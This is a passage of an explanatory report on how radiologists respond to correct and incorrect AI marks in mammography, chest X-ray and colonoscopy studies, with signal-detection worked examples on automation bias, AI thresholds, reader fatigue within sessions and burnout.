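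The programme already records reading times, which could help. If the extra minute spent on falsely flagged scans shrank from month to month, radiologists might be ignoring the flags, or they might have learned to recognize a calcified falx quickly. Their response to correct flags would distinguish these explanations, but as in the Seoul colonoscopy comparison, no one recorded which flags clinicians examined.

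Such a record would need the radiologist's first impression, the time the flag appeared, the final report and an independent verdict on the scan. Even then, useful flags may be too rare. If there were 60 in 14 months, that would be about four a month across the whole programme, too few to reliably detect a drop in acceptance from 90% to 75%. Researchers could add old scans with small, correctly flagged bleeds to the ordinary worklist, as Evans and colleagues did with mammograms. In emergency work they would also have to intercept the report before anyone acted on it, since a radiologist who finds a bleed usually reports it by phone.

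## How mammogram readers respond to wrong AI marks

In the veterans' survey, radiologists complained far more about false alarms than about missed bleeds. A false alarm puts a mark on the screen, but when the AI misses a finding, it leaves the scan unmarked, as it would a clear one, so readers may not notice how much missing marks affect them. *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) measured how mammogram readers respond to both errors and found that missing marks did more harm. The full study, published in *Radiology* in July 2026, examines automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard evidence against it.

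### Sixty mammograms, read twice

Ten readers from Britain's NHS screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI. Six weeks later they read them again with Lunit's AI software, which marked every region it scored at 10 or more out of 100. Cameras tracked their eyes. The researchers knew from pathology or three years of follow-up which women had cancer, and they deliberately included many AI errors.

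| | AI result suspicious | AI result clear |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 26 | 14 |
| No cancer | 14 | 6 |

On the 14 cancers the AI missed, median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it, or from ten cancers to between five and six. On the 14 normal mammograms the AI wrongly marked, median specificity rose from 21% to 39%. The typical reader wrongly recalled 11 of those women without AI and eight or nine with it.

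One of the normal mammograms suggests that false marks could sometimes help readers. The AI made three marks on it, scored 35, 35 and 10, AuntMinnie reports. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked something for recall when they read it without the AI, but only two did with it. The low scores may have reassured them. The same marks without scores might have had the opposite effect.

Median reading time rose from 25 seconds for mammograms with no marks to 34 seconds for those with four or more. The marks may not have caused all of that increase, since a complicated mammogram takes longer to read and probably gets more marks.

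### Where the readers looked

A fixation is a moment when the eye rests on one spot. Readers made 0.44 fixations per second with AI and 0.47 without it on the cancers the AI missed. Fixations on the false alarms lasted 0.54 seconds with AI and 0.56 without it. (AuntMinnie reports the shorter fixations for the missed cancers, but the researchers' abstract reports them for the false alarms.) Hall (2026) reports in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* that correct AI results did not change fixations.

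Taib and colleagues conclude that readers searched less when the AI had not marked the cancer. But the difference was about one fixation in a 30-second reading, which seems too small to explain why they missed four or five more of the 14 cancers. Readers may also have looked straight at a cancer and judged it harmless because it had no mark. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to know whether each reader's gaze reached the cancer.

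Gommers's doctoral thesis, *Improving Screening Mammography Interpretation* (2026), reports eye-tracking results for 12 Dutch radiologists who read 150 mammograms. With AI, their fixations covered 9.5% of the breast instead of 11.1%, and they spent 5.4 seconds on the area around a cancer instead of 4.4. The area under their ROC curves rose from 0.93 to 0.97. The journal article on the experiment, *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), describes this as a more efficient search. The search is efficient as long as the AI marks the right places, but a cancer elsewhere in the breast gets less attention.

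### How much reliance is reasonable?

Any reader who uses an AI's results sensibly will miss more of the cancers that the AI misses. In the earlier worked example, where the AI and the reader each had a d' of 2.2, the reader's best criterion was about zero alone, −0.85 after a flag and +0.83 without one. Those criteria give the following results:

| | Reader alone | Same reader, making the best use of the AI |
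|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, cancers the AI flags | 86% | 97% |
| Sensitivity, cancers the AI misses | 86% | 61% |
| Sensitivity, all cancers | 86% | 92% |
| False-alarm rate, normal scans the AI flags | 14% | 40% |
| False-alarm rate, all normal scans | 14% | 8% |

This ideal reader loses 25 percentage points on the cancers the AI misses, close to the 32 points Taib and colleagues measured, but is still better overall. A large loss on those cancers is therefore weak evidence of carelessness. The result for false marks is harder to explain, because the ideal reader would recall more of the women with false marks, but the British readers recalled fewer.

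Both of the readers' changes would also have occurred if they had simply become stricter about recall in the second round. By the standard formulas, the criterion for these 28 mammograms rose from −0.68 without AI to zero with it, and d' fell from −0.25 to −0.56. (d' is negative because the researchers chose cancers that the AI rated as harmless and normal tissue that it rated as suspicious, and the readers tended to misjudge the same cases.) The AI round always came second, so the study cannot fully separate the effect of the AI from a general change between rounds. A general change should also have lowered sensitivity for the 26 cancers that the AI marked. The eye tracking provides some evidence against a general change, since fixations changed only where the AI was wrong.

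### A test set full of AI errors

The AI was wrong on 28 of the 60 mammograms. Cancer was present in 26 of the 40 it marked suspicious (65%) and 14 of the 20 it marked clear (70%), so readers would have done better to ignore it. In ordinary screening, a clear result from a good AI is strong evidence that a woman has no cancer, so relying on it is much more sensible.

The share of cancers the AI misses determines how much the 32-point loss matters. If the AI misses 10% of cancers, the loss lowers overall sensitivity by about three points, but overall sensitivity still rises if the marks raise detection of the other cancers by at least four points. In this test set the AI missed 35%, so the marks would have had to raise detection of the rest by 17 points to offset the loss. Hall lists other limits the researchers acknowledge, including the small number of correct clear results, the use of one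 company's software and the readers' limited experience with AI.

A second experiment in Gommers's thesis had a less extreme mix and varied the order of the sessions. Nine Dutch radiologists read 150 mammograms, and the AI was wrong on 48 of them.

| Area under the ROC curve | Without AI | With AI marks shown from the start |
|---|---|---|
| AI right (102 mammograms) | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| AI wrong (48 mammograms) | 0.38 | 0.21 |
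| All 150 | 0.80 | 0.83 |

The overall gain was not statistically significant, but there was no sign of a net loss even though the AI was wrong on a third of the mammograms. Sensitivity on the cancers the AI missed fell from 27% without AI to 12% with it. The published averages imply that there were only nine such cancers, and the fall was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Specificity on the falsely marked normal mammograms hardly changed (60% without AI, 57% with it). The Dutch results therefore give some support to the idea that missing marks do harm, but none to the idea that false marks help. Unlike the other system, the Dutch one displayed marks only for regions that scored at least 43 out of 100.

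Showing the marks only when the radiologist asked for them made no significant difference. But in both versions, radiologists could see the AI's overall rating of the mammogram from the start, so they already knew whether it was rated suspicious.

### False results on chest X-rays

False alarms misled radiologists in an experiment that Bernstein and colleagues published in 2023. Radiologists read 90 chest X-rays, half of which showed lung cancer, and decided whether each warranted a follow-up CT. They read the set once without AI and three times with what they believed were different AI programs. The researchers had written the AI results themselves, labeling four X-rays with cancer as normal and eight normal X-rays as abnormal. They told the radiologists that the AI's results would stay in the patient's file in two of the AI sessions and would be deleted in the third. In one of the two sessions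 where the results would be kept, a box also outlined each suspicious area.

| Condition | Missed cancers, where the AI said "normal" | Needless follow-up, where the AI said "abnormal" |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| Result kept | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| Result deleted | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| Result kept, with box | 20.7% | 80.5% |

By the standard formulas, d' on these 12 X-rays fell from 1.9 without AI to −0.6 when the AI's result stayed on file, while the criterion moved only from −1.0 to −0.8. The radiologists followed the AI whether it called an X-ray abnormal or normal, rather than becoming generally stricter or more lenient.

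Bernstein's radiologists may have responded differently to false alarms because of how the results were presented. They saw the word "Abnormal" without a score, and the experimenter also read it aloud. They had reason to trust the AI, since it was right on 78 of the 90 X-rays. They also had less experience than the British readers, and may have thought ordering a CT was much better than missing a cancer.

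Deleting the results significantly reduced needless follow-up but not misses. Radiologists may hesitate to contradict an AI when the disagreement stays on file, and about a third of those in the veterans' survey felt legally vulnerable when they overrode it. Boxes significantly reduced misses but not needless follow-up. The drop in misses is surprising because the missed cancers had no box. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that boxes on other X-rays saved radiologists effort, leaving them more attention for X-rays without boxes. However, the session with boxes always came last, and each miss rate comes from only 20 readings by five radiologists, so the apparent benefit amounts to two or three readings.

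### Heatmaps and experience

Filippo Pesapane of the European Institute of Oncology in Milan led the 2026 simulation, mentioned earlier, in which radiologists received altered AI advice. According to AuntMinnieEurope, six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms, half of them with cancer, first unaided, then with AI advice, and finally with advice plus a heatmap of the areas that had most influenced the AI. The researchers moved 30% of the AI's recommendations up or down by one category of suspicion.

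When radiologists saw the AI's advice before deciding, the share of altered cases in which they followed the wrong advice fell from 36.1% to 17.8% with heatmaps. When they saw the advice after a first reading, the share in which they abandoned a correct answer fell from 33.9% to 17.2%. These reductions may overstate what heatmaps would do in a clinic. If the heatmaps still reflected the AI's original assessment, they could have exposed the altered advice, whereas a mistaken AI's heatmap would support its mistake. The heatmaps also came last, after the radiologists had seen many doubtful recommendations.

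In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Pesapane advises radiologists to form an opinion before looking at the AI's result, but doing so gave little protection in the Milan study.

Experience helps readers resist wrong AI advice, though not always enough. The least experienced pair in Milan followed wrong advice in 41.7% of cases when they saw the advice first, compared with 30.0% for the most experienced pair. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, false AI marks cut the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated unremarkable from 63% to 23%, but had no such effect on very experienced readers. This fits the British readers' ability to dismiss false marks. But *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which even very experienced radiologists rated only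 45.5% of mammograms correctly when a supposed AI suggested the wrong category, compared with 82.3% when it suggested the right one.

### Lowering the threshold

Taib and colleagues recommend that manufacturers choose thresholds that reduce missed cancers, since readers may dismiss false marks. They also recommend doing this without adding marks, because extra marks lengthen reading. Lowering the threshold alone cannot do both, because it adds marks on normal tissue as well as on cancers.

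Suppose an AI with a d' of 2.2 examines mammograms from 10,000 women, 60 of whom have cancer. Suppose also that when the AI doesn't mark a cancer, the reader's chance of finding it falls by 32 percentage points, as in the British study.

| AI criterion | Cancers without a mark | Cancers missed because they had no mark | Healthy women with a false mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | 16.5 | 5.3 | 545 |
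| 0 | 8.1 | 2.6 | 1,350 |
| −0.5 | 3.3 | 1.1 | 2,730 |
| −1.0 | 1.1 | 0.3 | 4,570 |

Lowering the criterion from 0.5 to zero gives about 300 more women a false mark for each such miss prevented. The next step gives about 890 more women a false mark per miss prevented, and the last about 2,600. If each false mark added nine seconds of reading time, the middle step would add more than two hours for each extra cancer found. The calculation assumes that readers would examine the marks as carefully as before, even though a smaller share of them would be correct. The threshold in the British study also had little room to go lower, because the software already marked regions that scored only 10 out of 100.

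In *Diagnostic performance with sensitivity/specificity optimized computer-aided detection to detect common abnormalities*, six radiologists read chest X-rays from 375 patients twice, a month apart, once with the software set for high sensitivity and once with it set for high specificity. For nodules, masses and other opacities, the high-sensitivity setting led to more false alarms by the radiologists, and their sensitivity did not differ significantly between the two settings.

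Whatever the threshold, a hospital cannot tell from the screen how many findings the AI failed to mark. In an editorial on the British study, Paola Clauser of the Medical University of Vienna warns that even experienced radiologists might not notice a change in the AI's performance after a software update. Hall reports that Clauser advises each hospital to test its AI regularly on a separate set of cases typical of its own patients.

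### Better discrimination with a more lenient criterion

*What can reader studies of radiologist use of AI models teach us* applied signal detection analysis to a larger experiment and found a different overall shift. In that experiment, 20 radiologists read 1,163 cases covering 127 kinds of abnormality. The data came from a 2021 test of software from the Australian company Harrison.ai, apparently the one in Seah, Tang and colleagues (2021), *Effect of a comprehensive deep-learning model on the accuracy of chest x-ray*.

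The analysis used a hierarchical model, which estimates discriminability and the criterion for each radiologist and each abnormality using data from the whole group. This makes the estimates more stable for rare abnormalities, which a radiologist may have seen only a few times. With AI, the radiologists' discriminability improved, but they also became more willing to report abnormalities, which raised their false-alarm rate.

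This is consistent with the British result. Readers tend to be more lenient after a mark and stricter without one, so their average shift depends on how often marks appear and how strongly readers respond to them. The British figures come only from cases the AI got wrong, while the Australian analysis also included cases it got right.

Accuracy would hide the change in criterion, because it mixes the criterion with discriminability. Suppose AI raises a radiologist's d' from 2.0 to 2.4 and lowers the criterion from 0.5 to zero:

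| | Without AI | With AI | With AI, if the criterion had stayed at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 69% | 88% | 76% |
| False-alarm rate | 6.7% | 11.5% | 4.5% |
| Accuracy at 50% prevalence | 81% | 88% | 86% |
| Accuracy at 1% prevalence | 93% | 88% | 95% |

The radiologist's accuracy rises by seven points in a test set with 50% prevalence, where the more lenient criterion appears to help, but falls by almost five points at 1% prevalence. Among 1,000 patients at that lower prevalence, the radiologist would find about two more of the ten with disease but raise 114 false alarms instead of 66. If the radiologist had kept the old criterion, the better discrimination would have cut false alarms to 44.

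## Reader fatigue during a reading session

A radiologist's criterion can drift within a single session, with or without AI. Fatigue may also lower d', which would be more serious because adjusting the criterion would not restore it.

### Mackworth's clock

During the Second World War, British radar operators detected fewer submarines and aircraft after 30 to 45 minutes on watch. The psychologist Norman Mackworth reproduced the problem by having observers watch a clock-like device for two hours. Its hand moved in small steps, and they had to report the rare occasions when it jumped two steps at once. They missed more double jumps after the first half-hour. Because of this decline, known as the vigilance decrement, Mackworth recommended limiting such watches to 30 minutes.

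Mackworth published the clock experiments in 1948, before signal detection theory reached psychology. A count of missed double jumps cannot show whether observers became less sensitive (a lower d') or adopted a stricter criterion for reporting a jump. A double jump also lasts only a moment, while a mammogram stays in view. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, count 608 studies of the vigilance decrement but only four of people doing their real jobs. In one of the four, airport baggage screeners who worked for up to an hour, with breaks when they chose, detected as many simulated threats as colleagues who worked for 20 minutes.

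### Reversing the second reader's order

In English breast screening, both readers usually take each batch of mammograms in the same order. If they become less vigilant as they read, both will be least vigilant for the same women at the end of the batch. The CO-OPS trial tested a remedy in which one reader worked through the batch backwards. *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings* (Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues, 2016) reports the results from 46 screening centres and 360 readers. Software randomly assigned each batch, typically of about 35 women, to be read in the same order or in opposite orders.

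| | Opposite orders | Same order |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 596,642 | 597,505 |
| Cancers detected | 5,272 (0.88%) | 5,212 (0.87%) |
| Women recalled | 4.14% | 4.17% |
| Readers disagreed | 3.43% | 3.48% |

None of the differences was statistically significant. The researchers had hoped to detect one extra cancer per 2,000 women, or 0.05 percentage points, and the confidence interval for the difference in detection (−0.02 to 0.04 points) just excludes a gain that large. The order also made no difference at the 16 centres where the second reader could not see the first reader's decision.

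However, reversing the order is a weak test for a small decline in performance. Suppose each reader misses 10% of cancers in the first half of a batch and 30% in the second, independently of the other. If they read in the same order, the pair misses 1% of the early cancers and 9% of the late ones, or 5% on average. If they read in opposite orders, the pair misses 3% throughout, which is two fewer cancers in every 100. This reduction is half the square of the difference between the two miss rates, so it shrinks quickly as that difference gets smaller. If the miss rate rose only from 10% to 15%, reversal would prevent one miss in every 800 cancers.

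About ten of every 1,000 women in the trial had a cancer that was found at screening or caused symptoms within three years. On the same assumptions, and ignoring arbitration, the gain the researchers hoped for would have required the readers' miss rates to differ by about 32 percentage points. The null result therefore makes a steep decline in readers' performance unlikely, but tracking each reader's results through a session is a better way to look for a mild one.

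### Recall and detection through a session

In the trial, the first reader's recall rate fell from 6.4% for the first woman in a batch to 4.6% for the 40th, while the odds of detecting a cancer hardly changed (odds ratio 0.99, 95% confidence interval 0.93 to 1.05).

Many readers read several batches without a break, so the 2024 analysis covered up to 200 women per session, which takes about two hours at the median pace. Recall fell from 4.7% at the start to 3.7% at the 100th woman and 3.2% at the 200th. The average time per woman fell from 74 to 55 seconds. Differences between the women cannot explain this, because the same pattern appeared in batches read in reverse order. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues also found the pattern when they compared only sessions above a given length, so it does not come from mixing fast readers' long sessions with slow readers' short ones.

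The study found no significant vigilance decrement among the readers, but its data don't rule one out. The odds ratio for detecting a cancer was 0.998 for every five women read. Compounded over 200 women, the odds fall by about 8%, with a confidence interval from a 21% fall to a 3% rise.

A fall of 8% is close to the fall observed in Norway. In *Does it matter for the radiologists' performance*, Backmann, Larsen and colleagues (2021) analysed 2.9 million readings by 148 radiologists. The table shows their estimates at four positions in a session, and the values of d' and c calculated from those estimates.

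| Position | Sensitivity | Specificity | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 88.6% | 94.8% | 2.83 | 0.21 |
| 60th | 87.7% | 95.2% | 2.82 | 0.25 |
| 150th | 85.9% | 95.9% | 2.82 | 0.33 |
| 300th | 82.4% | 96.8% | 2.78 | 0.46 |

The radiologists became stricter about what they reported, but their ability to tell cancer from non-cancer (d') hardly changed. Between the 10th and the 150th reading, each radiologist reported about 0.3 fewer cancers and 11 fewer false alarms per 1,000 readings. The true sensitivities were lower than the study's estimates, because it counted a cancer as missed only if the other radiologist had caught it.

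The English results fit the same explanation. Specificity rose from 95.3% over the first 30 women read in a working day to 96.5% after the 90th. If d' stayed constant, a reader who started at 80% sensitivity would end at about 76%, a loss the study could easily have missed. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues argue that the loss may be even smaller, because English readers recall women so readily at first that those they later stop recalling have only minimal signs of cancer.

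A long run of normal mammograms, rather than tiredness, could produce the stricter criterion through the low-prevalence effect, as Backmann's team suggests. Rest partly reverses the change, but this doesn't show which explanation is right, because a break from reading is also a break from normal mammograms. English readers recalled 5.0% of women at the start of a session after at least eight hours away, and 4.7% when the analysis also counted sessions that followed breaks as short as 20 minutes. Readers could also stop when they felt tired, so there is no record of how they would have done if they had carried on.

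### After a day's work or a night shift

Studies of longer working periods have found a different loss, in readers' ability to tell abnormal images from normal ones. Krupinski and colleagues had 40 radiologists and residents (doctors training in radiology) read 60 bone examinations, half with fractures, before and after a day of clinical reading. The area under the ROC curve fell from 0.885 to 0.852, according to the review *Fatigue in radiology*. If the two bell curves have equal width, d' fell from about 1.7 to 1.5, so this was not just a change of criterion.

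The readers' eyes also focused less accurately after work. In an eye-tracking study of some of the images, they took longer to first look at a fracture and viewed the images for longer, according to *Human Factors and Human-Computer Considerations in Teleradiology and Telepathology*. The English mammogram readers, by contrast, sped up. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* reports that residents' detection of fractures fell more than that of experienced radiologists. Some older studies of lung nodules on chest X-rays found lower detection late in the day, while others found no change.

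Reader fatigue may be worse on night shifts. Ruutiainen and colleagues checked 8,062 preliminary readings by ten residents on shifts of more than ten hours. Major discrepancies with the final report rose from 1% earlier in the shift to 2% in the last two hours. *Errors in Radiology* reports that 29% of the errors in 12-hour night shifts came in the last two hours, compared with the 17% expected if errors were spread evenly. Among 2.9 million examinations, Hanna and colleagues found more major discrepancies in longer and busier shifts, and later in a shift. A discrepancy can be a miss or a false alarm, so these figures do not show whether d' or the criterion changed.

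These results are compatible with the English trial. A batch of 40 mammograms takes 20 to 30 minutes, and the trial's readers were specialists who set their own pace and breaks. Residents on a night shift are less experienced, short of sleep and unable to choose when scans arrive. Krupinski's readers had already worked a full day, and half their test cases were abnormal, which would weaken any low-prevalence effect. The evidence suggests that readers become stricter within a session of an hour or two, and that they get worse at telling abnormal cases from normal ones after a much longer period of work.

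How tired readers feel is a poor guide to either change. In *Take a break* (Partridge, Taib and colleagues, 2023), 45 British readers examined 40 tomosynthesis cases, which took nearly two hours. Those who read without a break reported more fatigue afterwards (44% against 33% on a scale from 0 to 100%) and blinked more slowly, but accuracy was 87% in both groups. Median sensitivity without a break fell from 100% in the first half to 90% in the second, a difference that could be due to chance. The set had only 19 cancers, so the drop amounts to about one cancer per reader.

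### Adenoma detection late in the day

Few studies have examined whether AI helps more as a session goes on, and the best evidence comes from colonoscopy. *Assessment of the Role of Artificial Intelligence* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reanalysed two randomized trials in Wuhan, China, with 1,780 patients. One AI marked polyps, and another monitored how well the endoscopist inspected the bowel, including how fast the camera moved. The reanalysis compared the early and late parts of each morning and afternoon.

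A conference abstract from Montreal, *Computer-aided colonoscopy alert fatigue and its effect on adenoma detection*, compares an endoscopist's first three procedures of the day with the fourth to seventh, across 1,700 colonoscopies.

| Adenoma detection rate | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Wuhan, no AI | 13.7% | 5.7% |
| Wuhan, polyp detector | 25.3% | 14.7% |
| Wuhan, inspection monitor | 19.5% | 20.0% |
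| Wuhan, both systems | 27.8% | 35.4% |
| Montreal, no AI | 39.4% | 40.9% |
| Montreal, polyp detector | 49.9% | 39.9% |

Lu and colleagues concluded that AI could overcome the effect of time because the detection rate for all the AI groups combined changed little (23.0% early in a session, 22.1% late). With the polyp detector alone, however, detection still fell by more than ten percentage points, although the fall was not quite statistically significant. The detector multiplied the detection rate by 1.8 early in a session and by 2.6 late, but it added fewer percentage points late (9.0, against 11.6 early). The inspection monitor seems to have prevented more of the decline, perhaps because hurried endoscopists leave parts of the bowel unseen.

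In Montreal, the detector's benefit disappeared after the third procedure, while endoscopists working without it performed as well late in the day as early. That fits alert fatigue better than general tiredness. However, the benefit changed by 11.5 points with a margin of error of about 12, by a rough calculation from the published intervals, so chance could explain the change. Patients seen later in the day may also have differed from those seen earlier.

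A 2025 trial suggests the opposite. *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy* reports that AI raised the detection rate by 11.0% before noon and 15.6% after noon, with no significant change in procedure length. The noon cutoff is a crude marker of fatigue, since in the afternoon an endoscopist may have just started work or returned from lunch.

### Reading time, workload and burnout

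AI could also affect fatigue by changing how long the work takes. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, average reading time fell from 179 to 136 seconds with AI. *Development and evaluation of a deep incremental learning system*, a 2026 mammography study, reports a 19.5% fall, but only four radiologists took part. Neither result shows whether the time saving lasts through a long session.

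Other software slows readers down. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* (Gong, Bang and Lee, 2026) reviews 21 studies that used validated questionnaires, only three of them on imaging AI. In one of the three, a German study of prostate MRI, reading time rose 47% with AI, from 15.7 to 23.1 minutes, but radiologists' ratings of their workload did not change significantly, so a department that relied on the questionnaire would have missed the slowdown. The review rates the certainty of the evidence on imaging AI as very low.

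Burnout develops over months and is even harder to link to AI. Liu, Ding and colleagues surveyed 6,726 radiologists in China for *Artificial Intelligence and Radiologist Burnout* (2024). After adjustment, 40.9% of those who regularly used AI had symptoms of burnout, compared with 38.6% of the others. The odds were higher among those who used AI most, but a single survey cannot show whether the AI use or the burnout came first. AI users also read more images a day (a median of 131, compared with 100), and the adjustment may not have fully removed the effect of that difference.

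*Radiologist burnout* (Parikh and Lexa, 2026) describes another Chinese survey, in which radiologists who had used AI for longer reported less burnout. Radiologists who found AI exhausting may have stopped using it, which would produce that pattern even if AI didn't reduce anyone's burnout. Both surveys measured how radiologists felt, not how many findings they missed.

### Does AI help more or less late in a session?

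Software's performance doesn't decline with fatigue, so an AI should add more detections as the radiologist misses more cancers. A radiologist misses 11.4% of cancers at the 10th reading and 17.6% at the 300th, according to the Norwegian estimates. Suppose an AI flags 86.4% of cancers, as in the earlier worked example, and its errors are independent of the radiologist's. If the radiologist accepts 90% of its correct flags throughout, the AI adds 8.9 detections per 100 cancers early in the session and 13.7 late. But a radiologist who has become stricter may also require more evidence before accepting a flag. If acceptance falls below about 58% by the end, the AI adds fewer detections late in the session than at the start.

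Extra flags could instead lengthen the session and tire the reader more. For 200 mammograms, a false-alarm rate of 13.6% means about 27 false flags. At ten seconds each, they add four and a half minutes to a two-hour session. Sensitivity in Norway fell by about two percentage points per 100 readings, so the added time would lower it by less than 0.2 points by the end. Even if AI lengthened reading by 47%, as in the prostate study, the additional loss would be only about two points. In mammography, longer sessions are therefore unlikely to cancel the benefit of AI, and how readers respond to correct flags matters much more. The loss could be larger for CT or MRI, or at the end of a night shift, when readers' discrimination may also be falling.

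To decide between the predictions, researchers would need to randomize sessions to AI or no AI, shuffle the order of the scans, and follow patients long enough to identify missed cancers. They would then compare the AI's benefit early and late in the session. Reliably detecting the difference between 8.9 and 13.7 extra cancers per 100 would require roughly 1,000 cancers in each of four groups (early and late, with and without AI). At the English cancer rate, the trial would need more than 400,000 women.

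If the AI acted as a second reader and the software saved each radiologist's first decision, about 134,000 women might be enough, because researchers could directly count the cancers found only after a flag. They could also use these records to check whether radiologists accepted fewer correct flags, or more false ones, late in a session. Some sessions without AI would still be necessary to test whether radiologists read less carefully because they expect help.
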